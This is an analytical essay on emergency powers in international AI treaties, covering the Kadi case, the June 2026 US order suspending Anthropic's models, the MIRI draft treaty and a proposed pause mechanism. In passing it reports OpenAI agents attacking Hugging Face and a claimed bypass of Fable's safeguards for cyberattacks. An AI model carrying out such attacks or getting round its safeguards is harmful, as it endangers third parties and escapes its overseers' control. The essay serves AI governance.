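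A new treaty could state that its council's decisions take effect directly in domestic law, and the Senate could approve it on that basis. The wording would have to be very clear, as the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in Medellín v. Texas shows. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row. The Supreme Court agreed that the order bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not domestic law and that the president could not make it domestic law on his own. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

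Even very clear wording would not remove the worry about delegation, because a council that can set new limits for years to come has more lawmaking power than a court that decides one dispute. It would be safer for Congress to pass a statute that lets an American agency impose a limit when the treaty's council calls for one. Under the UN Participation Act, likewise, an American official makes the rule that binds companies. But an official could refuse unless such a statute made the rule compulsory, which would bring back some of the constitutional doubt.

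### The Kadi judgment

The European Union can easily turn UN sanctions into law, but its courts can strike that law down. On 17 October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its blacklist of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets two days later. Nobody gave him the evidence or a chance to answer it.

Kadi sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court largely refused to review the freeze, because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties. On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that every EU law must respect basic rights, including laws that carry out UN orders. It found that the freeze violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to an effective review in court and to his property.

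The court accepted that the authorities could freeze a suspect's money without a prior hearing, because a warning would let the suspect move it. But they had to give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, and they had given none in seven years. The court kept the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. In 2009 the EU added to its rules a duty to give reasons and consider replies. A court annulled Kadi's second listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2013 because the authorities had produced no evidence for the accusations. By then the UN had removed him from its own list after its ombudsperson reviewed his case.

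The EU's governments faced conflicting obligations throughout, since the Charter required them to keep the freeze and their own court ruled that they could not. Under the judgment, a government can still act first in an emergency, provided that it explains itself soon afterwards and a court can check the evidence.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A government that already has the legal power, or believes it has, can restrict an AI developer within hours. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two new models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models were Fable 5, which had gone on general release that week, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version available to few users. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own foreign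 employees in the United States, access to either model.

The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported this at 10.36 that evening. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the government allowed roughly 90 minutes.

On 26 June a second letter let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

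According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The letter was fast because of its legal form. Export rules let the Commerce Department send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter binds the company immediately, without a draft or public comments. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

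This letter relied on two provisions, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions whether they authorize it. One, a regulation published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. It defines that use narrowly, as work on listed military equipment. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the letter covered all foreign nationals everywhere, including Canadians, which the firm calls unprecedented.

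The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two of them Republicans, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had first completed the interagency review and public notice that the act requires for identifying such technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His answer relied on the usual practice for "is informed" letters, which does not really settle what the 2018 act requires.

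A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could cite distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, to argue that access is an export. The essay describes this argument as weak because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

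Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. Now that the letter's text is available, the government's case looks weaker. The department could probably restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but its power to cut off ordinary customers was doubtful.

The doubts did not delay the order's effect. A customer sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, as most companies would when a breach could mean prosecution. The letter gave no details of the security concern, much like Kadi's first listing, and Anthropic complained that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

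If a treaty council had asked for the same step, implementing it in the United States would have taken about five hours instead of the example's 90 days. But this case was unusually easy because one American company, Anthropic, controlled both models and could switch them off. The order restricted who could use them and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. No government could have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

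## Emergency clauses in draft AI treaties

The June 2026 order worked within hours because an American agency gave it to an American company. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would let an international body act with some of that speed. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they expect real negotiators to rewrite their draft.

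The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI easier to build.

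Limits like these go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level. Over the 730 days that an amendment took in the earlier example, it would fall to a ninth, so a developer could stay under the old limit with a model that would once have needed nine times as much computation. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

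### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The draft sets up an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. They can add others, but MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two. The council can act only by consensus. It appoints a Director-General for four years to run the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the monitoring of chips and training. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

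Other countries can join the treaty, but it creates no assembly for them. The council invites them to a review conference every three years and can let selected countries take part in the council's debates. The draft does not provide for an extraordinary session of all the members. It gives its main emergency power to the Director-General.

### The 30-day power

Under Article III, the Director-General can immediately change the computation thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research, if inaction would pose a security risk. The change needs no meeting or vote, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

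In the earlier example, governments learned of the danger after 15 days. If the Director-General then took two days to decide, the new limit would take effect on day 17. But if national regulators needed 90 days to put it into their own rules, developers would not have to comply until day 107, and the limit would have lapsed on day 47 unless the United States and China had both approved it. If every country already had a law that applied new limits within five days, developers would have to comply from day 22, 25 days before the limit was due to lapse.

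The 30-day power therefore depends on national laws that are ready in advance, which the draft does not clearly require. Article IV requires each state to ban training above the thresholds and lets the technical body change those thresholds, but it sets no deadline for states to update their rules.

Inspectors could fill part of this gap. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing, so either government can stop a new run of that size in any member country without waiting for the Director-General. The emergency power matters more for research and for smaller runs, which need no approval. The draft has no rule for a run that was legal when it began but exceeds a threshold the Director-General has just lowered.

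Either the United States or China can let an emergency change lapse on day 30 by withholding approval. They may also be able to cancel it sooner, because the council members' veto over the technical body has no exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed". On that reading, the United States could cancel a change within an hour of its announcement. A lawyer could reply that the clause on emergency changes is more specific and mentions a veto only for the period after 30 days. Negotiators would need to settle this, because the emergency power is of little use if the government whose company caused the alarm can cancel the change at once.

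The Director-General's position has a similar weakness. Both governments must agree to appoint or dismiss a Director-General, so either can prevent a dismissal the other wants. But if they cannot agree on a successor, the post could stay empty, and the draft names nobody else who can use the emergency power.

The clause is also loosely drafted. Nothing prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Because the clause covers any change, on paper it could also be used to raise a limit, perhaps to let a government train a defensive model quickly. The clause expressly covers the boundaries of restricted research in Article VIII, but the sentence that introduces it omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose details the technical body can propose to change. This is probably a mistake, but a government that disliked an emergency research ban could use it to dispute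 the ban.

### Pauses and inspections

If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, Article IV lets the technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Unlike a changed threshold, which lapses if the council does nothing, a pause has no expiry date. A government that wants the run to resume has to veto the pause openly, against the advice of the technical staff, and would be embarrassed if the model later did harm. The power to pause may therefore be stronger in practice than the power to change thresholds, although it covers only runs large enough to need monitoring.

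Neither power covers a finished model whose developer has broken no rule. The technical body can have chips switched off if it cannot verify what they are doing, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a model from use. Scher and colleagues explain that they concentrated on training because controls on use would be more invasive. This makes sense for a treaty that takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous model, but the break-ins of summer 2026 and the order to Anthropic involved existing models.

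Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects of secret work. If the Executive Council approves, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but dropped its red-light procedure. They instead require the council to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China would each have to approve any inspection of its own sites.

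The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, though lists agreed in advance should prevent most delays. The council can approve at most 20 inspections a year in any one country unless it agrees to raise the limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for other clauses, let the United States and the Soviet Union each carry out 20 short-notice inspections of listed sites a year for the first three years, without the other's permission.

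A member can also formally raise a concern about another member's conduct. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain its conduct within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It is unclear whether the five days start with the complaint or the acknowledgement. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council, which has no deadline and can find a violation only by consensus.

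Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, and readers can use those times to judge these deadlines.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

The largest cluster could complete eight banned runs in the 24 hours before inspectors had to be let in. But a site that large is very hard to hide, and inspectors should already be monitoring it. A secret cluster would more likely have 1,000 chips or fewer. With 1,000 chips, allowing five days for an explanation and one for access would leave almost six days for someone to notice the run and for the council to approve an inspection. That is tight but possible, provided the suspect is not on the council.

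### The right to attack

The fastest power in the draft is one that each member can use alone. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A state should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it can skip them in an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but a state with a seat on the council can block any finding against itself.

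The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption fits badly with the 30-day power. If the Director-General used that power to lower a threshold, a commercial training run that was legal the day before could become grounds for an attack.

The article's legal basis is also weak. The members would agree not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and it recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On any ordinary reading, training a model is not an armed attack.

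Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence whatever the treaty said, and that a written clause strengthens deterrence and helps prevent misuse. MIRI presents the draft as a way to avoid military conflict by giving governments other options. But under the draft, either of two governments can block an inspection or a finding of violation, while neither can block an attack. A treaty meant to avoid war should make the peaceful options at least as easy to use as force.

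### Amendments by two governments

Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the treaty. The council must send its proposal to all the members with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. With a council of two, the United States and China could change every member's obligations immediately. Scher and colleagues comment that amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV doesn't require it.

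The amendment would probably still bind the other members, because by ratifying the treaty they would have consented in advance to whatever the council later agreed. Such advance consent is lawful, but very few of the environmental treaties that Bélanger and Morin studied provide for it.

A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

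Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence and because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. That may be true of countries that only buy chips. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The country would have good reason to demand a vote and enough leverage to get one.

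The clause could also cause trouble in the United States, where the Senate normally has to approve changes to a treaty. An American representative on the council could accept new obligations for the country without asking the Senate. A similar problem worried the court in the methyl bromide case, even though the international decisions at issue there were much narrower.

### The earlier version

An earlier MIRI version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the Director-General the same 30-day power but puts it under a different kind of council, with a very different approach to voting. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

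| | Earlier version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Extending a 30-day change | Majority of those voting, if 24 hours bring no consensus | Consensus |
| Approving an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
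| Amending the treaty | Every member accepts, or the council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days | Consensus of the council |
| Meetings of all members | At least once a year, plus special sessions | Review conference every three years |

Under the earlier version, the United States and China could both vote against extending an emergency change and still lose. The council needs only ten members present, so six votes could be enough to keep a new limit in force worldwide. A suspected state could vote against its own inspection but could not block it. Changing the main text would be much harder than under the later draft, because one member's objection would defeat an amendment.

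The earlier version also provides for special sessions of all the members but does not specify who can call one or how much notice members must receive. A special session could revise the treaty's technical annexes if the Executive Council recommended the change. The emergency power would still belong to the Director-General and the council.

For emergencies, the earlier version is better because no single government can end a measure that most of the council considers necessary. But the United States and China seem much less likely to sign it, because other countries could outvote them on one of their most important industries. Scher and colleagues say that the two-member council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and they are probably right. Under that council, however, an emergency measure lasts at most 30 days if either government objects.

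### Treaties without an emergency body

Other proposals rely on national authorities. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a "conditional" treaty that would allow the development of powerful models under close supervision. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a computation threshold and audit models above it during development. Under the proposal, if the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments should make sure its developer pauses work on it.

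This is an advantage in a crisis, because governments would have agreed in advance what should trigger a pause, and nobody would need to call a meeting. However, Scholefield and colleagues recommend provisions without drafting the treaty's text. They set no deadline for a pause and do not explain what happens if the institutes disagree. Their abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but their provisions make governments responsible for enforcing a pause.

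Disagreement seems likely. As Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to trust its results. If the American institute declared an American model safe, foreign institutes might have little evidence to challenge it. China had no single official institute when they wrote, so it was unclear who would speak for it.

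Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (2023) would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a cap on training computation. It provides for no emergency session and has no voting rule for changing the cap. But it requires each state to prepare an emergency plan for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and to test the plan regularly. The MIRI draft and the conditional treaty have no such requirement, although either would work much better with one.

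The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on AI training. Each state must assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or moratorium, but decides this for itself. States need not apply the convention's rules to activities that protect national security.

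A majority of the convention's parties can call a conference at any time. The conference can exchange information, recommend how to apply the convention, and consider amendments, which enter into force only after every party accepts them. It cannot issue emergency orders. If the parties met the week after an AI disaster, they could recommend a common response, but each government would decide whether to follow it.

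## Which emergency powers an AI treaty would need

An emergency meeting about a dangerous AI system is useful only if its decision can change what the developer does before the danger passes or becomes irreversible, as it would, for example, if someone published or stole the model's weights.

### How much time governments would have

An attack in progress leaves almost no time to call an international meeting. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack was probably over before anyone could have called one. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face analysis that The Decoder reported. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI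 took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

Governments would have more time to respond to a dangerous training run, because large runs can last for weeks or months. Competitors also need time to match a new ability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, governments would have roughly seven months to agree on a general limit before a second country could build a similar model.

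Faster progress shortens these periods. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the pace has doubled, a 242-day legal delay, like the Vienna adjustment's, now allows as much progress as 16 months did before.

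### A training run that alarms its monitors

The following incident and its numbers are invented for illustration. The 60 states from the earlier example have an AI treaty whose technical staff monitor large training runs. One run has 45 days to go when tests show that the unfinished model can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. Nobody had predicted this. The monitors notice after three days, faster than OpenAI did in July.

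The host state, where the run is taking place, doubts the result. It argues that the testers gave the model tools a real attacker would not have, and it wants the run to finish. A rival government wants the run stopped immediately, and most other states want more evidence.

Competent people often disagree about evidence of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that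 its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

So even a carefully defined trigger would not settle the argument in the invented case. An investigation as long as METR's, which took 77 days, would finish about a month after the training run.

The table compares three treaties. Under the first, members can only make recommendations or amend the treaty, so it has two columns. The second allows adjustments like those under the Montreal Protocol, and its members choose a one-week waiting period. The third allows temporary binding orders, which a council must later confirm. In all three cases, the monitors are the same and every state already has a law letting officials apply the treaty's decisions to developers within two days.

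| Days | Recommendation | Amendment | Montreal-style adjustment | Temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Convene, including notice | 3 | 3 | 183 | 0 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal delay | 0 | 620 | 7 | 0 |
| Implement at home | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 630 | 197 | 6 |
| Total if regulators need 90 days | 98 | 718 | 285 | 94 |
| Must the host state comply? | No | Only if it ratifies | Yes | Yes |

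If the members can only recommend measures or amend the treaty, they recommend a pause on day 8, but the host state ignores them and the run ends on day 45. An amendment would come far too late to stop the run.

A Montreal-style adjustment that lowers the cap on training computation binds every member, including the host state, from day 197. That is five months too late for the run in question, but just within the seven months a rival might need to build a similar model, so the adjustment could help with the next dangerous run.

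If the treaty allows temporary orders, the head of the technical staff issues one on day 4, requiring a 14-day pause. The developer stops on day 6, with 39 days of training left. Inspectors repeat the tests without the disputed tools, and the council has until day 18 to confirm the pause. If it does not, training resumes and the run ends 12 days late.

The temporary order works only because the domestic law already exists. If regulators needed 90 days to apply the order, it would reach the developer on day 94, seven weeks after the run had ended and long after the order had lapsed.

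### The powers, and who should hold them

The incident suggests that a treaty would need five emergency powers: to pause a run, to lower a threshold temporarily, to secure evidence, to instruct the staff, and to confirm, extend or lift a measure. The table gives one workable design, in which a Director-General heads the technical staff and a 15-member council has permanent seats for the United States and China. A state cannot vote on whether to pause a run on its own territory or lift such a pause. Negotiators could reasonably choose other numbers.

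| Power | Who decides | Vote | Longest duration | Domestic law needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run or the use of a model | Director-General | None | 14 days | Statute requiring an agency to enforce the order within two days |
| Lower a computation threshold | Council | 10 of 15, including the United States or China | 210 days | Rules that refer to the treaty's current threshold |
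| Preserve evidence and admit inspectors | Director-General | None, but 12 council votes can stop an inspection | 180 days for records, 30 for an inspection | Duty to keep records, and a legal right of entry |
| Instruct the technical staff | Council, or a special session of all members | Simple majority | One year | Visas and legal immunity for staff, and a duty on developers to report to them |
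| Confirm a pause | Council | 10 votes | 90 days | The same statute, with review by a court |
| Extend a pause once | Council | 10 votes and the host state's consent | 90 days | The same statute and court review |
| Lift a pause or a lowered threshold | Council | 8 votes | Not applicable | Power to withdraw the domestic order at once |

### Pausing a training run

Only a pause order can stop the run in the example before it ends. The Director-General should be able to issue one alone, because council members may need days to get instructions from their governments. The treaty should require credible evidence of serious danger, but not proof, since proof might take as long as METR's investigation. The Director-General should also have to give written reasons within two days.

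The order must forbid further training, use or copying of the unfinished model. If it banned only training, the developer could start using the model immediately. The treaty should also allow the use of a finished model to be paused, which the MIRI draft does not.

The main argument against this power is that many alarms will be false, and a pause helps the developer's competitors. The cost of idle equipment should be modest, because the chips can do other work during a pause, but losing a lead is more serious. If the United States is seven months ahead, a 14-day pause uses up about a fifteenth of its lead, and 104 days, the most the table allows without the host state's consent, would use up half. An order longer than 14 days should therefore also cover comparable runs in other countries, if inspectors find any. This would be harder to enforce, but without it the host state could fairly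 complain that the treaty was helping its rivals catch up.

Some countries have larger gaps in their domestic law than others. China requires models to be registered and tested, which already puts officials in regular contact with developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The United States would probably need a new statute, because the June 2026 export-control order rested on doubtful authority and did not stop any training. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. These would include temporary restrictions on operations, with limits that courts can enforce.

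### Lowering a threshold for everyone

Pausing one training run is not enough if the dangerous ability came from a new training method. Other developers could copy the method and reach the same ability with less computation than the treaty's threshold. In the example, the council could lower that threshold by about day 10.

The council should decide whether to lower the computation threshold, because the change would affect developers in all 60 states who have done nothing wrong. As Finke notes, models keep improving below any limit on computation, so a lower threshold may burden many companies and still miss the danger. If the new method needs very little computation, no reasonable threshold will cover it.

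The council should still have the power to lower the threshold, within strict limits. It should not be able to raise the threshold or to cut it below a third of the figure in the treaty. Based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a cut to a third would offset about a year of that progress. The lowered threshold could last 210 days, just long enough for members to complete a Montreal-style adjustment, which takes at least 197 days. If they do not adopt one, the old threshold returns. Runs already under way should continue under monitoring unless the Director-General pauses them individually.

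Domestic preparation is mostly a matter of wording. If a national law forbids training above "the threshold currently in force under the treaty", a new threshold can take effect immediately, but a law that states the number must be amended each time the threshold changes.

### Evidence and inspectors

An order to preserve evidence is the least burdensome of these measures and probably the easiest to defend. It requires a developer to keep its logs, test results and saved versions of the model. Without these records, nobody may ever learn what happened in a real emergency. If the alarm proves false, the developer has used little more than some storage space.

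Evidence is of little use if nobody outside the country can see it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes letting the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would need little new technology.

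The difficulty is secrecy. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily, so inspectors would reveal little that is new. That is probably too optimistic, because a spy may get some of a company's secrets after months of work, while an inspector with full access could see most of them in a week.

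METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a more promising model. Anthropic shared confidential data with METR but could remove confidential material from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Treaty inspectors could likewise examine material on site, take none of it away, and report only their findings to the council. Governments would have to trust conclusions they could not check, so the inspectors should come from several countries, including the host state and at least one of its rivals.

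An inspection should begin unless 12 council members vote to stop it, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons. The treaty's staff should also inspect sites routinely, so that an emergency visit does not look like an accusation. Each state needs a law that punishes the destruction of records and gives inspectors a right of entry. The American statute on chemical weapons inspections, for example, lets the government seek a search warrant if the owner refuses entry.

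### Instructions to the technical staff

A simple majority of the council is enough to tell the staff to repeat a test, compare results from different countries or prepare technical advice, because these instructions don't impose anything on a state. If the council is deadlocked, a special session of all 60 members should be able to give the same instructions.

The treaty should, however, require the staff to report any serious finding to every member within two days, without waiting for instructions. In the example, the host state could then dispute the result but could not keep it from the other members.

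A detailed report of how a model broke into power stations would help attackers, and even a short one would reveal to competitors that such a model is possible. The full report should therefore go only to officials with security clearance, while other members get the conclusion and a description of the risk. The staff also depend on developers for information, so domestic law must require developers to report. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

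### Confirming, extending and lifting a pause

The Director-General's pause order should lapse after 14 days unless ten council members vote to keep it. Letting the pause continue unless the council voted to stop it would protect better against indecision, but it would also let one official and a minority of states stop a large company's main project for months. A positive vote seems a fair requirement for a pause of more than two weeks.

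A confirmed pause should last up to 90 days, long enough for an 11-week investigation and a decision on its results. The council could then extend it once, for another 90 days, but only if the host state agreed. Otherwise, the run could resume on day 108. The other states would have gained more than three months and much better evidence, but would still have to persuade the host state or adopt a general rule.

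Eight votes should be enough to lift a pause at any time, so that a minority cannot keep it going. Finke observes that developers who expect a limit to expire can use the wait to prepare for a burst of work afterwards. A known end date would let the developer in the example collect data and chips during the pause and make up some of the lost time. Lifting the pause in stages, with new tests at each stage, would reduce this problem.

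### What should still need ratification

Emergency powers should let a council apply the treaty's existing duties quickly. They should not let it invent new ones. A permanent change to a threshold can go through the adjustment procedure, but states should have to ratify any amendment that would:

- ban a new kind of activity, such as publishing certain research
- change the council's membership or voting rules
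- lengthen the maximum duration of an emergency measure
- create new penalties or authorise the use of force

The treaty should not let its council enlarge its own powers during a crisis, when governments are least likely to object. Such changes also need domestic legislation and money, so a quick vote would achieve little.

Negotiators can prepare some of these amendments in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in quiet times and adopt after a crisis. They cite the Kigali Amendment, for which the United States had a full draft years before the political conditions were right. A ready draft would help, but it would not shorten the legal delay after adoption.

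The treaty also needs a rule on leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. A state that gave notice on the day of the order would still be bound for all 104 days of the proposed pause. It could avoid the last three months of a lowered threshold, but that is a reasonable trade-off for making the treaty easier to join.

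### Would great powers accept being outvoted?

An AI treaty with emergency powers most needs to restrain developers in the United States and China, but neither country has much reason to let others decide for it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked whether the country might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. A veto would let the two governments block any order against themselves, but without one they may stay out, leaving the treaty to govern only countries that matter much less.

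No voting rule removes this problem completely, but the proposed design reduces it. Other states could not pause an American or Chinese run for more than 104 days without that government's consent, and they could not lower the threshold unless the United States or China voted for it. Each of the two would also gain a way to pause the other's runs, which answers part of Vance's question. Both have accepted something similar on a narrower subject, since neither can alone block a chemical weapons inspection of its own sites.

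Even so, judging by their positions in 2026, neither would sign. If they insisted on a veto, negotiators should first accept one over confirming a pause and lowering thresholds, and try hardest to keep the 14-day order, the preservation of evidence and the staff's duty to report free of any veto. In the example, the run would then resume on day 18, but governments would know much more about the model than they did on day 3.

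Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that the hard problems of AI oversight need both countries' direct involvement. That is true, but it doesn't mean the two should decide alone. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international agency because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. The power stations at risk in the example could be in any of the 60 countries.

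### Is national action faster?

A national government can act faster than any council. It has police, courts and authority over the company. The June 2026 order took effect within hours, and in the example, the host state could have stopped the run on day 3. An international procedure might delay the response if officials waited for the Director-General instead of acting themselves.

The treaty should therefore let the host state act first. If it stops the run on its own and admits inspectors, the Director-General need not issue an order. The international power is for cases where the host state will not act, perhaps because it disputes the evidence or does not want to lose its lead. Other governments can then restrict the model's use at home or refuse to sell chips to the developer, but they cannot lawfully enter its data centre and stop the run.

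### Would the powers be abused, or never lapse?

A state that is behind in AI has a reason to support pausing the leader, and because the evidence will often be ambiguous, it can do so without admitting its motive. Emergencies may also become routine. If models keep improving this quickly, some new ability will alarm someone every few months, and the council could issue successive temporary orders that amount to a permanent ban no parliament approved. Even when each order ends on time, the practice of issuing them may persist, as Kreuder-Sonnen's cases suggest.

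These are good reasons for limits that the council cannot change. A pause of one run should last at most 194 days, including any extension. The Director-General should need new evidence to pause the same run again, and the council should not be able to lower the threshold a second time until members have voted on an adjustment. A panel of independent judges should review the evidence within 30 days and be able to cancel an order that has no reasonable basis. The developer should get the reasons early enough to answer them, as the Kadi judgment required of the EU.

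Even within these limits, a determined majority could misuse the powers and delay a developer by several months. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a dangerous training run is. Anyone who thinks it very unlikely will reasonably prefer a treaty with only recommendations and inspections.

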